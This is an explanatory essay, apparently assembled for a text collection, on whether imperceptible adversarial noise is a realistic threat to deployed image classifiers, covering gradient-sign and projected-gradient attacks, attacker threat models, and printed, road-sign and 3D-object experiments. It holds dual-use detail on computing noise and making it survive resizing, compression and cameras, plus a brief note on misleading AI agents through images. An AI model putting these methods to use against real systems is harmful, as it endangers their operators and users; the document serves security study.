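# Whether small-noise adversarial attacks are a realistic threat to deployed machine-learning systems

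## What a small-noise attack is and what it needs outside the laboratory

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns a label, such as "dog" or "spam". An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make such a model make a mistake. Most ways of designing one leave visible traces. For example, a spammer might misspell the words that set off a filter, and any reader can see the misspellings. In a small-noise attack, the attacker starts with an input that the model labels correctly and adds a computed change that makes the model return a different label but is too slight for a person to notice.

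Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made these attacks famous with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested several networks, including AlexNet, then a leading system for recognising objects in photographs. For every image they tried, they found a nearly identical one that the network got wrong. In one illustration, AlexNet labels a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich". Across 64 such images, the average change was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The pattern of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, computed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got about half of them right.

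*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter without making it much harder to read. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) used gradients to evade several common kinds of classifier. Spammers were already attacking filters when researchers took up the problem, but the later work on images began from a surprising property of neural networks, with no particular attacker in mind. This difference matters for judging how realistic the threat is.

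### How an attacker computes the noise

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they minimised the length ‖r‖₂ of the change r, on condition that f(x + r) = l and that every pixel stayed within its legal range. Later researchers mostly turned the problem round: they fixed in advance how large the change may be and looked for the most damaging one within that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem in essentially this form:

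maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here δ is the noise, y the correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss, which training reduces. For most classifiers, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 means a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one image to raise the loss. Both use the gradient, which shows whether the loss rises when each adjustable number is increased or decreased. Standard machine-learning software can compute the gradient for either the weights or the image.

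The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and a common choice for colour images is 8/255. An image file usually stores each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each number up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A mid-grey of 128, for example, can become anything from 120 to 136. Most people would see no difference in a busy photograph, but on a patch of clear sky a careful viewer comparing it with the original might notice a faint grain. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used budgets of up to 16/255 in the main experiments of *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

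The budget is only a rough measure of visibility. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that the usual pixel measures do not track perceived distance and that the choice between them is arbitrary. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is not noticeable, yet it changes many values along the photograph's edges by far more than 8.

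The quickest way to find damaging noise is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once and uses only its signs. To raise the loss, the attacker increases each value in the image by the full budget, ε, if its gradient is positive and decreases it by ε if its gradient is negative.

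Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

After each step of size α, the operation Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new image. Against networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget and took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the scale of 0 to 255. Seven steps of 2 could change a value by 14, so the search can reach the edge of the budget and, because Π keeps it within the limit, continue improving along that edge.

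Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They attacked Inception v3, a network trained on the same collection. Even at a budget of 2/255, the one-step method halved the share of images labelled correctly. Raising the budget to 32/255 did little more damage, since one big step in a fixed direction soon amounts to crude noise. The repeated method did more damage with finer changes. The researchers also steered it towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, so that it produced gross mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane, rather than trivial ones, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog.

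None of these methods guarantees success on a given image, but an attacker who can compute gradients does not need a lucky starting point. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

### Why such small changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple arithmetic explanation of why small-noise attacks can work. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its n values by a weight and summing the results. To raise the score, an attacker adds a small amount ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one. Each change raises the score slightly, and if the weights have average size m, the total increase is εmn.

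A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for image classifiers, has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With ε = 8/255 and weights that all have size m, the matched noise shifts the score by about 4,722m. Noise of the same strength with random signs mostly cancels out, so its typical effect grows only with the square root of n and is εm√n, or about 12m. To shift the score equally, random noise would need a budget about 388 times as large. That is about twelve times the full range of a pixel, more than an image file can store.

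A shift of 4,722m is large compared with a rough estimate of how much the score varies between ordinary images. If their pixels varied independently, with a spread of a quarter of their range, the score would differ between images by about 97m. Real pixels resemble their neighbours, so this figure is only indicative, but it shows how a change that is tiny at every pixel can move the score by much more than the differences a classifier relies on.

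For a purely linear model, the sign method finds the worst noise within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was a quarter of the full pixel range. People can easily see noise that large, though they can still read the digits easily, so the result supports the mechanism but provides little evidence about whether the noise can be invisible. Their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, is more relevant to small-noise attacks because a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the label.

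Real networks are only partly linear. Many are built from linear pieces joined at creases, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats them as nearly linear over the short distance that the noise covers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that an original image and its altered version lay on different linear pieces, with more creases between them in the direction of the sign method than in a random direction. The paper presents this as a refutation, and it does refute the claim that both images share one linear piece. But the loss can still rise fairly steadily across many creases, and Mądry and colleagues found it close enough to linear at small budgets for one step to do nearly as well as several, though not at larger budgets.

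An experiment by Tanay and colleagues gives a stronger reason to think that vulnerability depends on what a network has learned to respond to as well as on the number of dimensions, n. They altered the first layer of a network that reads house numbers so that it responded strongly to patterns that hardly vary in ordinary images. Accuracy on the test images stayed at 92.0%, but the median size of the noise needed to mislead the network (measured as the length of the whole change) fell from 1.5 to 0.067, although the images had as many pixels as before. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists a rival account along these lines, in which networks pick up "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label in the training data but mean nothing to a person. An attacker changes those patterns and leaves alone the ones that people use.

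### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. In a query attack, the attacker finds the noise by sending many trial inputs to the target and observing its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the noise on a surrogate, a model they have, and then uses it against the target.

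An attacker learns more from each query if the system returns a score rather than only a final decision, because a score shows whether a trial image came closer to the goal even when it failed. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) therefore treats attackers who receive a score separately from those who receive only a final decision.

Transfer works because models trained separately tend to share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues computed noise that misled one network on 100% of the digits they altered, and the same altered digits misled a smaller network only 20.3% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as strong never misled the smaller network, and random noise more than four times as strong misled it 5% of the time, so the strength of the computed noise doesn't explain the 20.3%.

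NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions but justifies them as worst-case tests. It calls black-box attacks the most practical. Biggio and Roli argue that no attacker knows nothing about the target. Anyone attacking an image classifier, for example, at least knows that the inputs are pixels and roughly what the training pictures showed.

### Five conditions for an attack outside the laboratory

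Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no tie to a specific security concern. They asked researchers to state a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker would realistically choose small noise against a deployed system only if five conditions hold at once.

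1. The attacker can alter the input. Laboratory code gives the attacker the exact numbers that enter the model. Someone who uploads an image file has nearly that much control, whereas someone who hopes to mislead a passing car's camera has to change an object in the street. It also matters whether the attacker picks the starting image or has to work with whatever turns up.

2. The attacker can compute the noise. This takes the model's weights, or enough queries, or a surrogate that resembles the target closely enough.

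3. The noise survives capture and processing. Printing, photographing, resizing and compressing all disturb pixel values, sometimes by more than the noise itself. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that the network still misclassified a large fraction. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and got a less favourable result for the attacker: printing destroyed the noise unless the attack took the printer and camera into account from the start.

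4. The attacker has a reason to stay unnoticed. A tight budget is a handicap, and it is worth accepting only if somebody is looking at the input and would step in. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of freedom that an attacker may have, from changes that nobody could detect to any input at all, and they doubt that the strictest of these describes real attackers.

5. No cheaper attack does the job. If a face-recognition lock opens for a printed photograph of its owner, a burglar has no use for computed noise.

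Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Noise that has to survive a camera, or carry over to an unknown model, generally has to be stronger, which makes it easier to see. An insider who can write directly into the image stream avoids the camera, but probably has simpler ways to do harm. Even if one of the last two conditions fails, the system may still be highly vulnerable to an attack that anyone could see.

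### Possible, practical and observed

People who disagree about the threat often mean different things by "works". An attack is possible if someone has made it succeed under conditions they chose, usually with access to the model's weights. It is practical if it succeeds against a deployed system with the access, skill and money that a real attacker could be expected to have. It is observed if someone has used it against a deployed system for a purpose other than research. Security organisations have begun to sort threats in a similar way. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue now has a filter to separate emerging techniques from mature ones.

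Much of the older argument did not separate these grades. In 2018, Tanay and colleagues argued that real applications were potentially under serious threat, in reply to some researchers who had read the phenomenon as a theoretical result without practical implications. They cited other researchers' experiments, including Kurakin's. Such experiments can show that an attack is possible and sometimes that it is practical, but they cannot show that anyone has used it. NIST's "most practical" concerns only what the attacker has to know. A black-box attack may still be unrealistic because the attacker has no way to place the noise or no reason to hide it.

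Because small-noise attacks are designed to escape notice, a lack of observed cases is hard to interpret. It is still some evidence that they are rare, since their results, such as a fraudulent payment or a banned image that gets past a filter, can lead an investigator back to the input. Biggio and Roli advise designers to simulate attacks before deployment rather than wait for such cases, and to add countermeasures where necessary. Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should look ahead, but want them to favour situations motivated by real-world scenarios and to give at least one convincing example for any set of rules they study in the name of security.

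## Whether any attacker needs noise that people cannot see

Keeping perturbations small makes an attack harder, and in 2018 Gilmer and colleagues asked whether any real attacker would have to do so. They looked for a product, service or system that somebody would plausibly want to attack and where the attack would work only if people could not tell the altered input from the original. They found no compelling case.

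### How much freedom attackers have

Their argument depends on classifying attackers by how much freedom they have over the input. Some must alter an input that somebody else supplies, while others can choose or build their own. Attackers also differ in what the finished input must still look like or do.

| Attacker's freedom | Who picks the starting input | What the finished input must do | Example |
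|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Someone else | Look identical to the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Someone else | Still show the same person, object or event | Pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | Look or sound like an ordinary input | Hidden command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | Carry a particular message or function | Spam |
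| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Mislead the model | Stolen phone |

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that looks for copies of the broadcast. The stream must still show the match, but viewers want to watch it and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates already use such tricks, and some film a television screen. A person who uploads an intimate picture to harass someone can also make visible changes. The victim must remain recognisable, but viewers have no particular interest in whether the picture has been altered.

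In the voice-assistant case, the attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement, so that a device in somebody's home unlocks a door or buys something. Gilmer and colleagues admit that this example needs some convenient assumptions. Someone has to be listening, since otherwise the attacker has no reason to hide the command. The device must also carry out the command without confirming it aloud, because a spoken reply would reveal the attack. Even if both assumptions hold, the attacker can make the recording from scratch, and it only has to sound ordinary.

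A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can word it any way or turn it into a picture designed to confuse the filter. The spam doesn't have to resemble any original message. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has even more freedom, because nobody is watching and the thief can hold anything in front of the camera.

Well over fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker with much less freedom than this. In their standard set-up, the attacker is given a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small pixel distance of the original. This set-up most closely matches the indistinguishable change in the table, the only kind for which the search found no example.

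### Who has to be fooled

Some of those papers mentioned real attacks as motivation, usually briefly. Gilmer and colleagues examined five of these attacks and asked whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose small noise.

The most common example was an altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car miss a junction. The attacker has to fool the car, but usually nobody else. They could cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Makers of self-driving cars already have to plan for missing signs, because the wind blows signs down. Even the sticker attacks that researchers have demonstrated on signs are easy to see. A subtle attack could last longer, since somebody may put a fallen sign back up. But Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review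 Review* (2018), a software engineer's commentary on the argument, suggests hanging a fake branch in front of the sign, which drivers would see without suspecting an attack.

Malware has to get past a classifier and still run on the victim's machine. Its author has no reason to change only a few of the features that the classifier extracts from the program, because nobody compares the new program with an old one. Sophisticated malware authors already encrypt the harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it. Two papers on defences nevertheless assumed that malware authors would change only a few features.

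In the face-recognition case, a checkpoint admits only people on a list. Researchers designed glasses that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. If a guard compares the wearer's face with the system's match, the glasses fail because the guard sees two different people. An attacker would do better with a prosthetic disguise that fools both the guard and the system. If the guard does not compare the faces, the attacker only needs to avoid looking suspicious.

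A driver who wants to escape speeding tickets has a better reason for subtlety, because the plate should look normal if the police stop the car for something else. But people can review the camera's photographs, and a driver who gets someone else's ticket can contest it in court. Noise that people cannot see would not stop a reviewer from reading the correct number. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph, a retractable cover or some fake mud would keep both the reviewer and the software from reading the plate.

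Cheque fraud raises the same difficulty. Suppose noise that people cannot see makes a cash machine misread a cheque and pay out too much. A bank teller who later checks the image against the transaction sees the amount the customer wrote and reverses the payment. An ordinary forgery may well suit the fraudster better, because the teller also sees the larger amount.

In these last three cases, the person who might step in can compare the input with the model's answer. Small noise leaves the true content visible, which makes the model's mistake easier to catch. It can hide an attack from someone who sees only the input, but to fool someone who also sees the answer, an attacker needs a change that misleads people too, such as a disguise or a forgery.

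### Why a small pixel distance is a poor guide to what people see

Even an attacker who did need invisible noise would have little reason to keep to the usual budget, which limits how much each pixel's value may change. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can escape notice and still exceed that budget many times over. Where the side of a dark building with a pixel value of 50 meets a bright sky with a value of 200, the shift changes values by 150, nearly nineteen times a budget of 8.

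Pixel distance can also understate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a change with a small pixel distance can alter what people see, for example by removing an important edge. A larger budget would not solve this problem, because it would allow obvious changes along with subtle ones.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested pixel distance against human perception. Participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and strengthened an alteration step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. The researchers analysed answers from the 42 of 68 participants who passed attention checks.

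People noticed different kinds of alteration at very different totals of change across all pixel values, so they weren't judging by that total. On the panda image, the median total at which people noticed the alteration was 1,068,581 for noise from the fast gradient sign method and 8,928 for scattered dots. The noise changed 268,203 values by an average of about 4 steps (out of 255), while the dots changed 288 values by 31 steps each.

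Adding up the pixel changes in another way would not make the measure match what people notice. In the cat image, the researchers altered 288 red values by equal amounts, either at random places or around the eyes. At the same strength, the two alterations are equally large by every standard pixel distance. But people noticed the change around the eyes at a median of 37 steps and the scattered change only at a median of 62.

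The figure of 4 steps for the sign-method noise is half the common budget of 8, so we cannot safely call noise at that budget "too slight to notice" when somebody is comparing versions. But the participants had an unusually easy task, because they had just seen the original and could return to it at any time. A real inspector may have no original, as Sen and colleagues acknowledge.

A more recent experiment removed that advantage. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted 50 images, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. At the smaller budget they also mislabeled more of the unaltered images, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses.

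The same paper compared four attack methods at a budget of 16. Ten people each saw 40 images and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method and only about 30% from each of two others, so attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility. Because all 40 images were altered, the percentages only show how the methods compare, not how often people would spot the noise in ordinary use.

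Researchers have looked for better measures of how different two images look to people. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measures the distance between two images by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them, and reports a correlation of 0.94 between this distance and human judgements across several kinds of attack. Sen and colleagues had found that a distance of this type did not fit their participants' judgements. Both results can be true, because a measure may rank attacks well without predicting when a person will notice a given change. Gilmer and colleagues also thought it awkward to use neural networks as judges when the aim is to test how easily neural networks can be misled.

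Some attackers drop the limit on pixel changes and recolour or retexture parts of an image. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 crowd workers saw pairs of images for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered image 47.6% of the time for one method and 43.3% for the other; 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter test. Participants were screened for colour blindness and attention, and an attack passed only if they rated its images as no more modified than real ones, within a fixed tolerance. With 346 participants, all six attacks studied failed.

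Whether people notice the noise depends on how long they look, whether they have a reason to be suspicious and whether they know the original, so an attacker cannot calculate it from a formula.

### Stealth can help without being necessary

A less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it, and Gilmer and colleagues do not say that attackers are indifferent to being seen. Someone who uploads a photograph with faint noise can claim to have posted an ordinary picture, but someone caught putting a bag over a stop sign would find it harder to give an innocent explanation. Defenders who discover a trick can also block it or train the model on it, so an attacker who plans to reuse it many times has more to lose from discovery than a thief with one stolen phone.

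These advantages come in degrees, and an attacker can give up some of them to gain others. If noise within a budget of 8 does not mislead the model, the attacker can try 16, crop the picture, or start from a different one. A defence that stops only the faintest noise prevents none of this.

How long an attack lasts also depends on whether software can recognise it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks cybercriminals can compute an adversarial example cheaply but would find it expensive to build a tool that produces many different attacks without "obvious watermarks" that give them away. A visible attack that changes every time may therefore be harder for software to recognise than invisible noise that carries such a mark.

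Apruzzese and colleagues also criticise the 2018 paper for looking mostly at computer vision and deep learning, and for commenting on research published before 2018, when companies used machine learning much less. The paper does focus on those areas, although it also discusses spam and malware. But the first criticism does little to show that attackers need invisible noise. Nobody looks at a program's raw bytes or at network traffic as they would a photograph, so attackers in those fields have even less use for a change too small to see.

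In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues reported that they had looked for a realistic case in which an attacker needs noise that people cannot see, and had found none. Their search doesn't prove that no such case exists, and they allowed that one might still emerge. The date matters because one candidate, AI agents that read images and web pages on a user's behalf, hardly existed at the time.

### What people notice on an altered phishing page

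Phishing is a good test of the argument because the attacker has to fool detection software and then a person. A phishing page imitates the site of a bank or another company to collect passwords.

In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues built a detector that caught 98% of the phishing pages in their test data and wrongly flagged 4% of the legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways that visitors could see: adding a row of small images at the bottom, introducing typing errors, making the password field readable, or changing the background. They kept only the altered pages that got past the detector. They also used real phishers' pages that had got past a security company's commercial detector in 2022.

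The researchers recruited 470 people in the United States and divided them into two equal groups. Each person saw screenshots of pages from 15 well-known brands, one per brand, and rated how legitimate each looked. Both groups saw seven genuine pages. The first group's other eight were ordinary phishing pages, and the second group's were four pages altered in the laboratory and four from real phishers. The researchers told everyone that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people who come across such a page by chance.

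| Phishing page | Share that participants recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered | 51% |
| Altered with typing errors | 85% |
| Altered in the other three ways | 50–56% |
| Made by real phishers, past a commercial detector | 63% |

The two groups correctly identified 86% and 88% of the genuine pages, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain their different results on phishing pages. Typing errors clearly made people suspicious. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the other three alterations and ordinary phishing.

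Participants also explained their ratings in written comments. Of the usable comments on pages with typing errors, 69 of 93 mentioned the errors. On other pages, only 8 of 61 comments mentioned the images at the bottom, 11 of 137 mentioned the readable password, and 3 of 89 mentioned the changed background. Many people recognised the last three kinds of page as phishing, but most of those who explained why gave another reason, such as a request to log in where the real company would not ask for one.

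Replacing an entire background changes far more pixels than a typing error does, but people's suspicion depended on whether the change looked wrong for the page. The background aroused somewhat less suspicion where it blended with the rest of the page (46% recognised those pages) than where objects stood out against it (57%). People who said they often visited a brand's site were slightly worse at judging pages that carried its name.

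These numbers come from participants who saw screenshots without web addresses and could not click on anything. Yuan and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to phones or to every kind of alteration, and the absence of a significant difference does not prove that an alteration has no effect. But a phisher must avoid alarming a victim who can leave the page at any moment, and three plainly visible changes got past the software without making people noticeably more suspicious. In the terms of the 2018 classification, the phisher needs a non-suspicious input, and using only invisible noise would restrict the attack unnecessarily.

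Yuan and colleagues' detector analyzes the page's code, whereas the victim sees only what the browser displays. A phisher can therefore make large changes to the code that never appear on the screen. Such an attack is invisible to the victim, but the perturbation does not have to be small.

### When invisibility matters

Invisible noise helps an attacker when someone who would intervene sees the same input as the model. The thief with the stolen phone faces no such person. The pirate's viewers see the altered stream but do not want to stop it, and the phisher's victim does not see the altered code. In all three cases, the attacker can make changes of any size without losing anything.

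If someone is watching, the attacker has to look innocent to them, but that seldom means making only tiny changes to an original image. The changes may need to be nearly that small if the person can compare the image with the original, or if any visible alteration would prompt a check. Suppose an agency licenses a photograph to a website, and an editor there compares the published copy with the agency's file. The editor would notice cropping or recolouring but might miss faint noise.

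Invisible noise helps an attacker only if a person who noticed it could act in time. A teller can reverse a payment the next day, but a reviewer who studies a car's camera footage after a crash cannot prevent the crash. The noise also stops protecting the attacker once the model's answer reveals the attack. A user watching an AI agent work on a web page may find nothing odd in a picture they both see, but may still stop the agent when it starts to do something nobody asked for. Noise in that picture is most useful to an attacker if the user can see the picture but not what the agent does next.

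## Getting the noise onto the input: files, cameras and road signs

Sceptics often object that real attackers cannot get small noise onto a model's input. How far this is true depends on how the input reaches the model.

| Route | What the attacker can change | What disturbs the noise on the way |
|---|---|---|
| A file the attacker uploads | Every pixel, including the background | Resizing, compression |
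| An object the attacker shows to a camera | The object's surface, in colours a printer can produce | Printing errors, camera noise, distance, angle, light |
| A scene the attacker does not own, such as a road | One sign or a small area, for as long as nobody intervenes | The same, and all of it varies as the camera moves |

Attackers in the lower rows of this table can sometimes gain more control over the input. For example, someone who replaces a phone's camera feed with a prepared file during an identity check has nearly as much control as someone who uploads a file directly.

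### Uploaded files

Websites usually resize and compress a picture before a model classifies it. Suppose an attacker uploads a picture of 3,000 × 3,000 pixels and the website shrinks it to 300 × 300 by averaging. Each pixel in the small picture is now the average of 100 original ones. If the attacker raised some of those by 8 and lowered the others by 8 at random, the changes mostly cancel out and the average moves by only about 0.8. If the attacker changed all 100 in the same direction, it moves by the full 8. An attacker who knows the final size can therefore compute the noise for the small picture and enlarge it. (Some software keeps only a few of the original pixels instead of averaging, which opens the way to a different attack, where the small picture shows something that the large one conceals.)

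JPEG compression disrupts the noise more, because it saves space by storing fine detail less exactly, and small noise is largely fine detail. Kurakin and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16/255, then counted how many of the pictures that had fooled the network were labelled correctly after each kind of processing. Changing the brightness or contrast restored the correct label for fewer than 5% of the pictures altered by the one-step method or the basic repeated method, and for fewer than 20% of those altered to get the least likely label. Blurring, random noise and JPEG compression restored it for up to 80–90% of the pictures altered by repeated methods.

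Those attacks did not account for the processing, but an uploader can. They can compress the altered picture themselves, test it on a surrogate model, and upload only a version that still works. If one photograph fails, they can try another. So the objection is weak for uploaded files. The attacker still needs the model's weights, a good surrogate or many queries, which is harder than placing the noise.

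### Printed photographs

Attackers lose much of this control when the input comes through a camera. In their 2016 test, Kurakin and colleagues printed original and altered photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages by hand with a phone. Software used codes in the corners of each page to find the pictures, straighten them and crop them to their original shape. They used 102 randomly chosen photographs for each combination of attack method and noise budget, and discarded a few photos in which the software could not read the codes.

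This table shows how often the network gave a wrong label. The steered method is the repeated one that aims for the least likely label.

| Method and budget (out of 255) | Altered, as a file | Altered, printed and photographed | Unaltered, printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, 16 | 63.7% | 63.6% | 20.2% |
| One-step, 8 | 69.6% | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| One-step, 2 | 64.7% | 45.5% | 34.3% |
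| Steered, 16 | 99.0% | 40.0% | 28.9% |
| Steered, 8 | 100% | 30.4% | 23.5% |
| Steered, 4 | 90.2% | 24.2% | 23.2% |

The last column matters because printing and photographing a picture causes mistakes even without an attack. At a budget of 16, the one-step noise added about 43 percentage points to the error rate, and at a budget of 2 it added about 11. The steered method was by far the most effective on files, but at a budget of 8 it added only 7 points after the pictures were printed and photographed. With about a hundred pictures in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance.

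Kurakin and colleagues think the repeated methods depend on subtle relations between exact pixel values, which the camera destroys. Their second experiment supports this. They selected pictures whose attacked files the network had mislabelled with high confidence, and expected these attacks to survive the camera better. But for the basic repeated method at a budget of 16, the network recovered the correct label for 60% of the selected pictures, compared with 40% of the randomly chosen ones.

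An attacker can avoid much of this loss of effectiveness by fitting the noise to the equipment. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* tested this with six pictures and an iPhone. The attack fitted the noise using the model's predictions for the physical version of each picture, and in many cases the model then got every photographed picture wrong, at noise budgets between 2 and 16. The same noise did poorly as a file because the attack had fitted it to the printed version.

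Noise that people can hardly see can therefore survive being printed and photographed. But both experiments used flat pages, and software straightened and cropped every picture. That correction, which isn't available to a camera in a moving car, removed most of the effect of distance and angle.

### "No need to worry"

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested how distance and angle affect the noise. They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car, then computed noise to fool YOLO, a detector (a program that finds and labels the objects in a picture). To favor the attack, they set the noise budget at 51/255, more than three times the largest Kurakin's team had used in its printed images.

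They cropped the signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The prints were much smaller than real signs, so these distances simulated viewing a real sign from a few metres away.

| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step noise | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated noise | 29% | 27% |
| Noise from the method of Szegedy and colleagues | 34% | 33% |

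From half a metre, the repeated noise cut the detection rate by more than half. From three times as far away, YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the plain ones. At that distance each camera pixel covers nine times as much of the sign, so fine noise averages out, much as it does when a website shrinks a picture.

Distance does not weaken every pattern, though. The researchers also computed noise against a separate road-sign classifier, and this noise was coarser. The one-step version lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. A pattern seems to work best at a certain distance and less well from nearer or farther away.

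For a road test, Lu and colleagues made larger prints, though still smaller than a real sign. They fixed these to a real stop sign one at a time and drove towards it several times with a camera behind the windscreen. On one approach the detector labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others. Lu and colleagues argued that a car could protect itself with a majority vote over successive frames. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

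The experiment had weaknesses. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, which left little room for any attack to lower the detection rate. The researchers also admitted that much of their attack targeted parts of the detector's output that had nothing to do with stop signs. They computed each pattern for a single picture, so the results show that such noise fails to carry over from one view to another, but not that noise computed for many views would also fail.

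### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, accepted that ordinary noise does not survive changes of viewpoint and changed the calculation. Instead of looking for the image that best misleads the model in one view, they looked for the one that does best on average over a whole range of views:

maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))] over x′, with t drawn at random from T

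Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and y the wrong label the attacker wants. Each t is one change the image might undergo before it reaches the model, such as being turned by 10 degrees and slightly darkened, and T is the range of changes the attacker expects. E is the average over T. The first term increases with the probability the model gives the wrong label. The second subtracts a penalty for the visible difference d between the altered and original images as the model would receive them, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

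Suppose one pattern gives the label "rifle" a probability of 0.99 from the front but only 0.01 from each side, while another gives it 0.6 from all three directions. The average logarithm of the probabilities is −3.07 for the first pattern and −0.51 for the second, so the second scores higher, although it is much weaker from the front. To find such a pattern, the computer draws a batch of random views, calculates how to change each pixel to make "rifle" more probable in each view, averages those changes, adjusts the pattern slightly, and repeats the process with new views.

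For solid objects, the researchers altered the surface colours and used a computer model to work out how the object would look from each viewpoint. They allowed for any rotation, for lighting between half and double the normal brightness, and for errors in the 3D printer's colours. They then printed a turtle and took 100 photographs while walking around it. The network, a standard ImageNet classifier whose weights they knew, labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and gave the correct label in 2. A baseball designed to be labelled an espresso was less successful. The network labelled it an espresso in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31 and gave the correct label in 10. It correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects every time.

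The turtle showed that a single pattern can work from many angles and in very different light. It is weaker evidence about distance, because the calculation covered only camera distances between 2.5 and 3.0 units. An attack on a road sign would have to work over a far wider range, since a car might first see the sign from 50 metres away and pass it a few seconds later. The attacker also decorated the entire surface of their own object, which nobody can do to a road without being noticed.

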